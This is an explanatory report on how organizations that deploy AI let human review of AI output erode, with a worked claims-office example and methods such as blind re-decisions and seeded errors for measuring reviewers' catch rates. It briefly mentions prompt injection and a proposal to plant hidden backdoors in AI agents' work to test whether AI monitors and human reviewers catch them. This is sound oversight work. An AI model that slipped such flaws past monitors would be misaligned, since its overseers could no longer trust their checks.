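# Countermeasures against drift in organizations that deploy AI systems

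## What is organizational drift, and why are users of AI prone to it?

Organizational drift occurs when everyday practice gradually moves away from the standard an organization set, without anyone deciding on the whole change. A hospital ward that requires two signatures for a dangerous drug may start accepting one on busy nights, and a year later accept one on most nights. Safety researchers developed the idea to explain accidents in spaceflight, aviation and shipping, where investigators often found that competent people had been doing their ordinary jobs.

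The idea of drift now also applies to organizations that use AI systems to draft decisions, letters or computer code. Under the European Union's AI Act, these organizations are deployers. The provider is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer seldom has much say over how the model works, but it does control human review, in which a person checks the system's output before or after it takes effect. Concern about drift among deployers is mostly about this review.

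### How standards slip

The best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. In the hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

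The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger case because she wanted to study an organization that had broken its own rules. She expected "amoral, calculating managers", she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but the archives showed that NASA had followed its decision procedure consistently. Engineers had noted erosion on the primary O-ring seals in 14 of the 24 earlier missions, according to Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. NASA classed the O-rings as parts whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle, but it repeatedly waived the launch constraint that came with that class because the shuttle kept returning. One manager said afterwards that erosion, once accepted and expected, "was no longer considered an anomaly".

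Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed. At each review, people compared the latest damage with the damage they had accepted last time instead of with the original requirement, so the limit moved a little each time and nobody noticed how far it had moved in total. NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", as Vaughan put it in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. By the eve of the launch, the worried engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia to a piece of insulating foam, after foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions.

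In Vaughan's account, the people involved were already following the rules and none of them was a villain, so the easy remedy of stricter rules would have done little to stop them.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries. Past the first the organization goes broke, past the second staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third, the safety boundary, an accident happens. Managers press for savings, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work toward the safety boundary. Rasmussen compared the daily variation in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules. Under these steady pressures, the variation adds up to what he called a "systematic migration" toward that boundary.

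Rasmussen also explained why layers of protection hide drift. Someone who skips one safeguard sees no effect, because the others hold. Each department can therefore relax its own safeguard, believing this is safe, while other departments relax theirs. He used the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge as an example. The people responsible for the vessel, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each economized in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. He expected people to use up any extra safety margin, and he thought safety campaigns worked only while somebody kept up the pressure. He considered it most promising to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it.

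The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this process drift into failure, and *Why we need new accident models* traces one case. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed off California when the screw mechanism that moved its horizontal tail failed. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval rose to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on flight hours, which at Alaska Airlines came to about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. In Dekker's reading, nobody broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes to the wear checks.

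*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) describes an imbalance of feedback. An organization learns at once how much time a longer maintenance interval saves, but has no comparable measure of the safety it gave up. The book also argues that the committees, approvals and regulators meant to protect an operation can contribute to drift, because they help decide which warning signs deserve a response. What counts as an incident changes as well. Leaving the wear check undone for 5,000 hours would have been a lapse before 1985, but a few years later that was the scheduled interval.

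### Why AI use supplies the conditions

Most AI output that a reviewer sees is correct. If a system is right 98 times in 100, the reviewer sees 49 sound drafts for every bad one, and each sound draft makes checking seem less necessary. This can lead to complacency, which is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it has usually worked. A complacent reviewer approves a draft without opening the source file. It can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a reviewer with this bias opens the file, sees a date that contradicts the draft, and approves the draft anyway.

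Pressure to increase throughput makes drift worse. Organizations commonly adopt AI to save labour, and once drafting is automated, review is the largest remaining labour cost. In Rasmussen's terms, the manager's wish to save money and the reviewer's wish for less work both now favour cutting back on review. The minutes a review takes are also much easier to count than the errors it prevents.

Reviewers rarely learn what they missed. An insurer that pays a claim it should have refused may never hear about it, and a customer whose claim is wrongly refused may give up. Deployers are worse placed than NASA was, because its engineers recovered the boosters and could see the eroded O-rings, while a wrong decision that a reviewer has approved looks the same as a right one.

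*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, observes that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Without practice, operators lose manual skill and the ability to recall how the process behaves, so a veteran who has watched a screen for years may be a novice again when a fault occurs. Handling the fault probably takes more than average skill, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cites laboratory findings that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing them.

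The deepest irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. She called this an "impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. She also reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

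Some parts of her argument apply to AI-assisted office work better than others. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on agents in white-collar work, applies it to a person who monitors AI agents and steps in when something goes wrong, which is close to the original situation. A reviewer of insurance claims has two advantages over a control-room operator. The reviewer can take ten minutes over a file without causing an accident, and errors turn up far more often than plant failures do, so the half-hour limit on attention applies less directly. The point about knowledge applies more fully, because someone who has never decided a claim unaided has little to compare a draft with. How much skill people lose is a separate, empirical question, on which there is evidence from aviation and medicine.

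### Recent applications to AI

Writers on AI adopted Vaughan's term in 2025 and 2026. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used it to describe companies that treat unreliable model output as reliable. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the central passage of Rehberger's essay, in which organizations lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. He argues that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. NASA made the same mistake with O-rings, but the inference is even weaker for prompt injection because an attacker can choose when to strike.

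The fullest treatment of the subject, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers the companies that build frontier models rather than users of AI. It compares these companies with the organizations behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and draws four mechanisms from the literature on organizational failure. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. Prior success gives false assurance, because people take the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, means that the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. Finally, independent oversight erodes as inspectors grow friendly with the people they inspect.

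The first two apply to a claims department or a hospital about as well as to a laboratory. Structural secrecy may be worse for deployers, because another company holds much of what is known about a model's failures. Barkett and colleagues object that developers write, run and enforce their own safety policies. This oversight argument applies least to deployers, since a bank or a hospital already answers to a regulator, though perhaps not to one that examines how its staff review AI output.

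John Allspaw, who writes mainly for software engineers, comes closest to describing the deployer's daily situation in *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026). He borrows a sequence from Dekker and the engineer David Woods, in which a new tool raises expectations but also brings complications, and staff invent workarounds to cope with them. The workarounds hide the trouble, so the operation looks smooth from a distance, and when a problem finally gets through, managers call it human error. In one of Allspaw's scenarios, staff who edit AI-drafted messages to customers build up a private checklist of the model's recurring mistakes. After a run of messages without serious trouble, they edit more lightly and the checklist gets shorter, until a message containing a false promise reaches a customer. Allspaw constructed these scenarios to be plausible and does not present them as observations,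 but they illustrate how managers learn less about a tool when staff cope well with its problems.

### The trouble with hindsight

The evidence for this theory is weak because researchers usually identify drift after an accident, when investigators have collected the documents and people know which of many small changes mattered. Drift that causes no accident goes unreported. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure, and that the full record exists only after the failure has happened. Other research does not fill this gap. Sedlar and colleagues found 33 papers that applied Vaughan's concept to high-risk industries, but most were so conceptual that the usual tools for grading the quality of evidence did not apply.

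Some critics reject the idea of drift. Long (2025), in *Fallibility Realised is NOT ‘Drift into Failure’*, objects that people count an uneventful period as success until something goes wrong, and then relabel it as drift. The concern about selection is fair, because an airline may lengthen a hundred maintenance intervals without harm, and only the one followed by a crash gets studied. But the Alaska Airlines intervals were recorded with dates and numbers well before the crash, so anyone could have added up the extensions. Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study of shuttle missions in which reports of anomalies declined in the years before both accidents. The researchers thought people had probably stopped considering the anomalies worth reporting, although the decline alone could also mean that the shuttle was improving.

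Two ideas can help distinguish drift from improvement before an accident reveals which it was. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes that investigators first establish how common a practice is in normal work, so that they do not treat a widespread routine as one person's error. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether rule changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift. They proposed this test for the published policies of AI developers, but a deployer can apply it to its own procedures.

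### Six months in a claims office

For example, a hypothetical claims office employs 20 reviewers to check 10,000 AI-drafted insurance decisions a week, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. Each review takes 4 minutes, so the reviewers spend 667 hours a week on them, or about 33 hours each. Deciding a claim without the AI takes 20 minutes, so the same staff could decide only 2,000 claims in those hours.

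Reviewers' catch rate is the share of wrong drafts they detect. Suppose it is 70% when they open the claim file and 20% when they spend 1 minute reading only the AI's summary of it, and that errors are equally common in large and small claims. The office begins by fully reviewing every draft.

| Month | What the office changes | Reason at the time | Wrong decisions leaving the office each week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
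| 1 | Cancels the weekly meeting about errors that came to light on appeal | Two meetings running had nothing to discuss | 60 |
| 2 | Stops having reviewers decide a few claims from scratch each week | The results nearly always matched the AI's | 60 |
| 3 | Lets reviewers read only the summary for claims under €500, 40% of the total | A backlog after a holiday, and small sums | 100 |
| 4 | Moves internal audit from monthly to quarterly | Three audits found a reviewer's sign-off on every file | 100 |
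| 5 | Raises the summary-only limit to €2,000, 70% of the total | No complaints about the small claims | 130 |
| 6 | Rewrites the procedure to match current practice | New staff found the old text confusing | 130 |

A sensible manager could defend any row, though none of the reasons is based on a measurement of the catch rate. Nobody decided to let more than twice as many wrong decisions through, and after month 6 nobody is even breaking a rule.

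The manager's screen shows the override rate, which is the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. If reviewers change only drafts that are wrong, this rate falls from 1.4% to 0.7%, because they now correct 70 drafts a week instead of 140. The AI system appears to have improved, and the lower rate could well be used to justify relaxing review further. Review also takes 350 fewer hours a week. Once the office has given those hours to its telephone lines, restoring the earlier level of review means taking people off the phones. The example is also optimistic in one respect, because it keeps the full-review catch rate at 70% even though the reviewers stopped practising in month 2.

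### Where the countermeasures aim

Several of the proposed remedies address the missing feedback. Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organization places among real AI outputs to test whether reviewers detect them. In month 3, they could have revealed the 20% catch rate within weeks. Re-baselining means measuring human review again against a fixed standard and restoring it where it has slipped, so that people stop judging it by last month's practice. Near-miss reporting counters structural secrecy by collecting errors that somebody caught or that by luck did no harm. It would partly replace the meeting that the office cancelled in month 1, as long as staff still think such errors are worth reporting.

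In a manual-operation exercise, staff do the work without the AI system for a planned period. The exercise is meant to interrupt the loss of skill that began in month 2.

Other measures act on the decisions to relax controls. Independent challenge means having a proposal, such as the €500 limit, reviewed by people who do not report to those who benefit from it. A dissent channel gives a reviewer who thinks the limit is a mistake a formal way to object and a right to an answer, so that the objection does not end with the supervisor who has the backlog. A sunset clause ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. This is meant to prevent the kind of escalation seen between months 3 and 5, when one exception became the starting point for a larger one. With an expiry date, the office would have had to justify €500 again on current evidence before anyone could propose €2,000. High-reliability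 organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected, combine several of these practices.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on deployers from outside the organization. These duties are meant to hold under production pressure, because a manager who could waive an office rule to clear a backlog has no power to waive a law.

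## When is less human review a sound decision rather than drift?

Human review is not always worth protecting, although all of these measures assume it is. If an AI system decides better than the people who check it, an organization may make fewer mistakes and save money by checking less. Keeping full review also gives up much of the automation the organization bought. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that general-purpose AI delivers its promised automation only to the extent that people relax their oversight, because a reviewer often has to redo an analysis to find an error in it.

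### How review can add errors

In the claims office example so far, reviewers change only wrong drafts, but real reviewers also overturn correct ones. Of the office's 10,000 weekly drafts, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right. Suppose reviewers catch half of the wrong drafts and wrongly overturn 1.5% of the right ones. They miss 100 errors and create 147 new ones, so the office issues 247 wrong decisions a week. Without review, it would issue 200 and have 667 more hours a week.

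Review lowers the number of errors only if reviewers correct more drafts than they spoil. If the AI's error rate is p and reviewers catch a fraction c of the errors, they break even when they spoil c × p / (1 − p) of the correct drafts. If 200 of 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, the break-even rate is 0.5 × 200 / 9,800, or about 1.0%. A 70% catch rate raises it to 1.4%. A more accurate AI system lowers it. If only 50 of the 10,000 drafts were wrong and reviewers caught half of them, the break-even rate would be about 0.25%.

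By the same calculation, a quick check can be worse than none. In month 3 the office let reviewers read only the summary for 4,000 small claims a week. The drafts for 80 of these claims are wrong, and reviewers who catch 20% of them find 16. If they also introduce errors into 17 of the 3,920 correct drafts, the office would make fewer errors by dropping the check, and would save the 67 hours a week it takes.

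The override rate does not show whether reviewers' changes improve drafts or spoil them. If reviewers catch 100 errors and spoil 147 correct drafts, they change 2.5% of all drafts. A manager could take that rate for vigilance, although about 60% of the changes did harm. An office therefore needs to examine a sample of the drafts its reviewers changed, as well as measure their catch rate.

The sum also treats all errors as equally harmful. Review is still worth having if the errors reviewers catch are on average more than about 1.5 times as harmful as the ones they introduce.

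### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI was better alone, adding a person usually made the result worse, and when the person was better, the combination beat both. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

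The loss reappears in newer data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone, or 0.20 worse after the researchers removed outliers. Results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

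One reason for the loss is that people are poor at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions in 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. In 21% of cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, but people adopted its answer in only 34% of these cases. In 13% of cases the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of these cases. Overall, people rejected the AI's advice and kept a wrong answer in about 14% of all cases, and kept a right one in about 10%.

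Berger and colleagues had a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person settle disagreements. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. It would also take more staff time at the claims office, where deciding a claim without the AI takes 20 minutes instead of 4.

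Human overrides can greatly reduce accuracy when the AI is strong. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the output of a lie-detection model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the evidence from medicine is still thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies, and its pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy was too imprecise to show whether the combination helped.

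### Which cases still need a person

People add most when they have information that the system lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of additional information. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tests how well AI and human judgements predict whether research papers are accepted. The AI's assessment combined with two well-chosen human judgements predicted the decisions about as well as all ten human judgements did, and clearly better than the AI's assessment alone. Part of the advantage over the AI alone comes from the test's design, because the human judgements came from the same reviews that informed the decisions.

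This suggests sending reviewers selected cases instead of every case. Reviewers may not select the right cases themselves. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested using an AI's confidence to choose which cases people decide. Online participants judged whether statements were true and could see GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. When people decided every case, they were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when people decided only the cases with an estimate between 33% and 69% and GPT-4o handled the rest. An earlier radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues also favoured giving most cases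 to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by the AI.

Human review may not keep improving accuracy. The August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. That estimate is projected from how members of the public behaved with the older model. An experienced claims reviewer who can telephone a garage or recognize a forged invoice may add more.

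GPT-4o was wrong on about a quarter of the statements, whereas 2% of drafts in the claims office were wrong. When errors are rarer, reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct work to spoil, but they may also overturn the system less often if they trust it more. The experiments therefore show that review can make decisions worse, but not whether it does in any particular office.

### A tested reduction in breast screening

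In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace part of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

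A radiologist still read every examination and made the decision. Radiologists were instructed to call back women in the AI's extra-high-risk category unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. When the software failed to analyse an image, staff went back to standard reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, without a significantly higher rate of false alarms.

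A new screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was just within that limit. The result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in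 both groups.

These results are good evidence for reducing a second human check, but not for removing the first. The trial tested the risk scores and the image marks together, so it cannot show how well fewer readings would work without the marks. It covered one Swedish region and one AI product, and nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading mammograms. As Sánchez notes, the researchers did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

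The follow-up is the hardest part to copy in an office. A missed cancer is usually diagnosed later, and a Swedish registry records the diagnosis. Nobody keeps a registry of wrongly refused insurance claims, so an insurer would have to create its own way to measure them.

### Telling a decision from drift

Whether a reduction in review is drift depends on how it was made, not on its size. MASAI cut readings by 44%, and by month 5 the claims office had cut its review hours by 53%, but they made these cuts in different ways.

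| A sound reduction has | MASAI | The claims office, months 3 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decision by someone with authority | Researchers wrote a protocol and an ethics authority approved it | A manager responded to a backlog, and nobody decided to make the change permanent |
| Evidence about this use | A randomized comparison in the clinics concerned | The sums were small and few people complained |
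| A stated limit | Single reading only for scores of 1 to 9 | €500, until it became €2,000 |
| A measured outcome | Interval cancers over two years | None |
| A way back | Double reading remained in use | The office gave the spare hours to its telephone lines |

The person who approves a reduction in human review should answer for the resulting errors as well as the savings. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinize it and what triggers action. A trigger agreed in advance matters most once the organization has reassigned the saved hours. Restoring human review also requires people who can still do the work, and a limit on the reduction is easier to keep if the permission has an expiry date.

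Most deployers cannot run a trial with 100,000 people, but they can run a pilot. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a method for systems in which one AI component drafts an answer and another scores it. Experts judge a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release without human review. The organization adopts a rule only if the sample shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the rule's error rate is below the organization's limit. A person reviews the remaining answers. In a test on financial questions with a 5% error limit, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts judged more answers, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules that relied on the system's own high scores either exceeded the limit or released almost nothing.

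An office that checks 59 randomly chosen drafts and finds no error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If 5% of drafts were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct ones in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, which is just under 5%. For a limit of 1%, the office needs 299 drafts without an error. The result holds only while the system and the mix of claims stay the same, so the office has to test again after the provider updates the system.

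A reduction in review that meets all five conditions can still be a mistake, but the organization will be able to detect the mistake by measurement and reverse it. The conditions are just as useful for questioning existing review. An office that checks every draft out of habit, while its reviewers raise the number of errors from 200 to 247, has no better evidence for its practice than an office that has drifted.

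### What an average hides

A pilot that establishes the average error rate reveals little about rare catastrophic errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 10,000 contains such an error, the claims office would have to check about 30,000 drafts, its entire output for three weeks, and find none. Organizations can instead match the amount of review to the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. It warns that reviewing only overall performance takes little effort but detects harm to individuals late.

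Errors can also cluster. Twenty people deciding claims separately make different mistakes, whereas one AI system can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Suppose an update causes the system to misread one clause and refuse 60 valid flood claims a week. The overall error rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.6%, but every household with that clause gets the wrong answer. If twenty people reviewed these claims, each would see about three a week and might notice the pattern, though human involvement does not guarantee this. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model whose poor performance went undetected in routine hospital use until researchers tested it independently.

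Finally, an average doesn't help a person whose claim the insurer has wrongly refused. That person needs an explanation and someone who can change the decision. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility, which is a reason to keep people involved even where they don't improve accuracy. But a reviewer who approves a refusal after reading the summary for a minute can explain very little. If the office stopped reviewing drafts in advance, it could use the 667 hours a week it saved to decide 2,000 disputed claims from scratch, ten times the number of wrong drafts. However, this would help only the customers who dispute a decision.

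## How can an organization test whether its reviewers still catch errors?

The decision to keep or cut human review depends on the catch rate. The claims office never knew its catch rate because its software counts the drafts that reviewers change but doesn't record the errors they approve. Re-baselining is a routine for measuring the catch rate and restoring it when it has fallen.

The office first sets a standard, such as catching 70% of wrong drafts, the rate its reviewers achieved with the claim file open. It records the rate, the kinds of error it covers, and the measurement method. Later it measures the catch rate again by the same method and compares the result with the standard. If the rate has fallen, the office looks for the cause, corrects it, and measures again to see whether the correction worked. It repeats the measurement on a schedule and after the provider updates the AI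 system or a manager changes the procedure.

The standard has to stay fixed because a comparison with the recent past can miss a slow decline. Suppose the catch rate falls by 3 percentage points every quarter, and the office tests its reviewers with 1,300 known errors a quarter. Chance alone can make two successive quarters differ by about 3.5 points, so no single quarter's fall would be distinguishable from chance. But after a year, the rate would be 12 points below the standard. Someone with authority may still lower the standard, but that decision would be on record.

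### Asking reviewers, and watching them work

Asking reviewers how well they are checking is an unreliable test, though it is the easiest one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers wrote small functions with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which the visible checks did not expose. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

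In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 they only did something generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognize what it meant. The study used short laboratory exercises, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so professionals may do better on real work. Even so, the study gives little reason to accept reviewers' confidence as evidence that they catch errors.

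Review time is somewhat more informative. Tasks in which a programmer fixed the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 minutes for the others, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Programmers who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke rates and cursor movements did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones, so they would be poor measures of a reviewer's diligence.

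Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as the work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The claims office could log whether reviewers open the claim file, since in the example they catch 70% of errors when they do and 20% when they don't.

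The override rate gives a firmer result, because it sets an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose reviewers change 0.4% of drafts and 2% of drafts are wrong. Out of 10,000 drafts they change 40, while 200 are wrong. Even if every change corrects an error, they have caught 40 of 200, or 20%. In general:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

The catch rate is even lower if some of the changes introduce errors into correct drafts, so a high override rate does not prove a high catch rate.

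An organization can compare how often reviewers override the system with the system's measured error rate. When the claims office's override rate fell to 0.7%, a manager who knew that 2% of drafts were still wrong could have calculated that reviewers were catching at most 35% of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for using AI in software security, includes this comparison among its indicators of effective review. In Ghanem's view, an operator who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it.

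### Deciding some claims blind

To apply this limit, the office needs to know the AI's error rate, and it can't get that from reviewers who may be missing the errors. It can instead have a second person decide a random sample of the claims without seeing the AI's drafts or the first reviewer's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. When the decisions differ, a third person decides which is right.

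A blind decision takes 20 minutes. If each of the 20 reviewers made one blind decision a day on a claim that a colleague was also reviewing in the usual way, the office would collect 100 a week for about 33 hours of work. After ten weeks it would have 1,000. If 20 of the AI's 1,000 drafts on those claims were wrong, the office could be 95% confident that the AI's error rate was between about 1.2% and 3.1%. With an override rate of 0.4%, the catch rate would be at most about a third.

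The claims office had a similar practice and dropped it in month 2 because the results nearly always matched the AI's. With an AI error rate of 2%, competent reviewers should agree with it about 98 times in 100, so the agreement was no reason to stop.

A single reviewer can do a version of this by recording a judgement before looking at the AI's. Ghanem recommends logging how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer then disagrees with the AI. He cites research in which forming a judgement first reduced over-reliance on AI. Recording a judgement first also briefly returns reviewers to manual work. However, this method doesn't measure ordinary review, because someone who has just decided a claim unaided is much better prepared to judge the AI's draft than someone who starts with the draft.

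*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related record for AI-generated research work. Companies would track the defects in randomly selected outputs, how severe they were, how long they went undiscovered and what kind of human review each output had received. An insurer that recorded the kind of review could compare defects in claims reviewed from the full file with defects in claims reviewed from the summary.

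Real errors are too rare for an organization to measure the catch rate quickly. If the first reviewers had caught 14 of the 20 errors in the ten-week sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

### The airport precedent

Seeded errors get around this scarcity. The closest long-running precedent is threat image projection in airport security, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it, in case the bag also holds a real threat. In the European Union, screeners who score below a threshold must take more training.

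Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 test events from 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. They first asked how many events it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. When the average screener detected fewer than 90% of the projected items, about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them rather than luck.

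The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another. Screeners also detected projected items more often than real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners, or one year with another.

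The measurement became less informative over the four years. The average score rose, which left less room for differences between screeners. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 93 events in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

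There is much less evidence on seeding in AI-assisted work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes placing flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents at the companies that develop them, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. As of November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of those human reviewers. The airport results apply better to the statistics of testing than to the errors themselves, because a gun is visible in the image, whereas an error in a claim may be a policy clause missing from the draft.

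### How many seeds an office needs

Suppose the claims office adds 100 seeded errors a week to its 10,000 drafts. Reviewing those 100 takes less than 7 hours. If reviewers catch 80 of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the office can track the reviewers' catch rate as a group from week to week. The drop in month 3, from 70% to 50% overall, would probably have shown up within a week or two.

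Scores for individual reviewers take much longer, because each reviewer sees only five seeds a week. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. Buser and colleagues found that the formula described their data well. If a test of 100 events has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 requires 171 events (k = 1.71), and reaching 0.9 requires 386 (k = 3.86).

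| Seeds per reviewer | Weeks at five a week | Reliability of a reviewer's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 171 | 34 | 0.80 |
| 386 | 77 | 0.90 |

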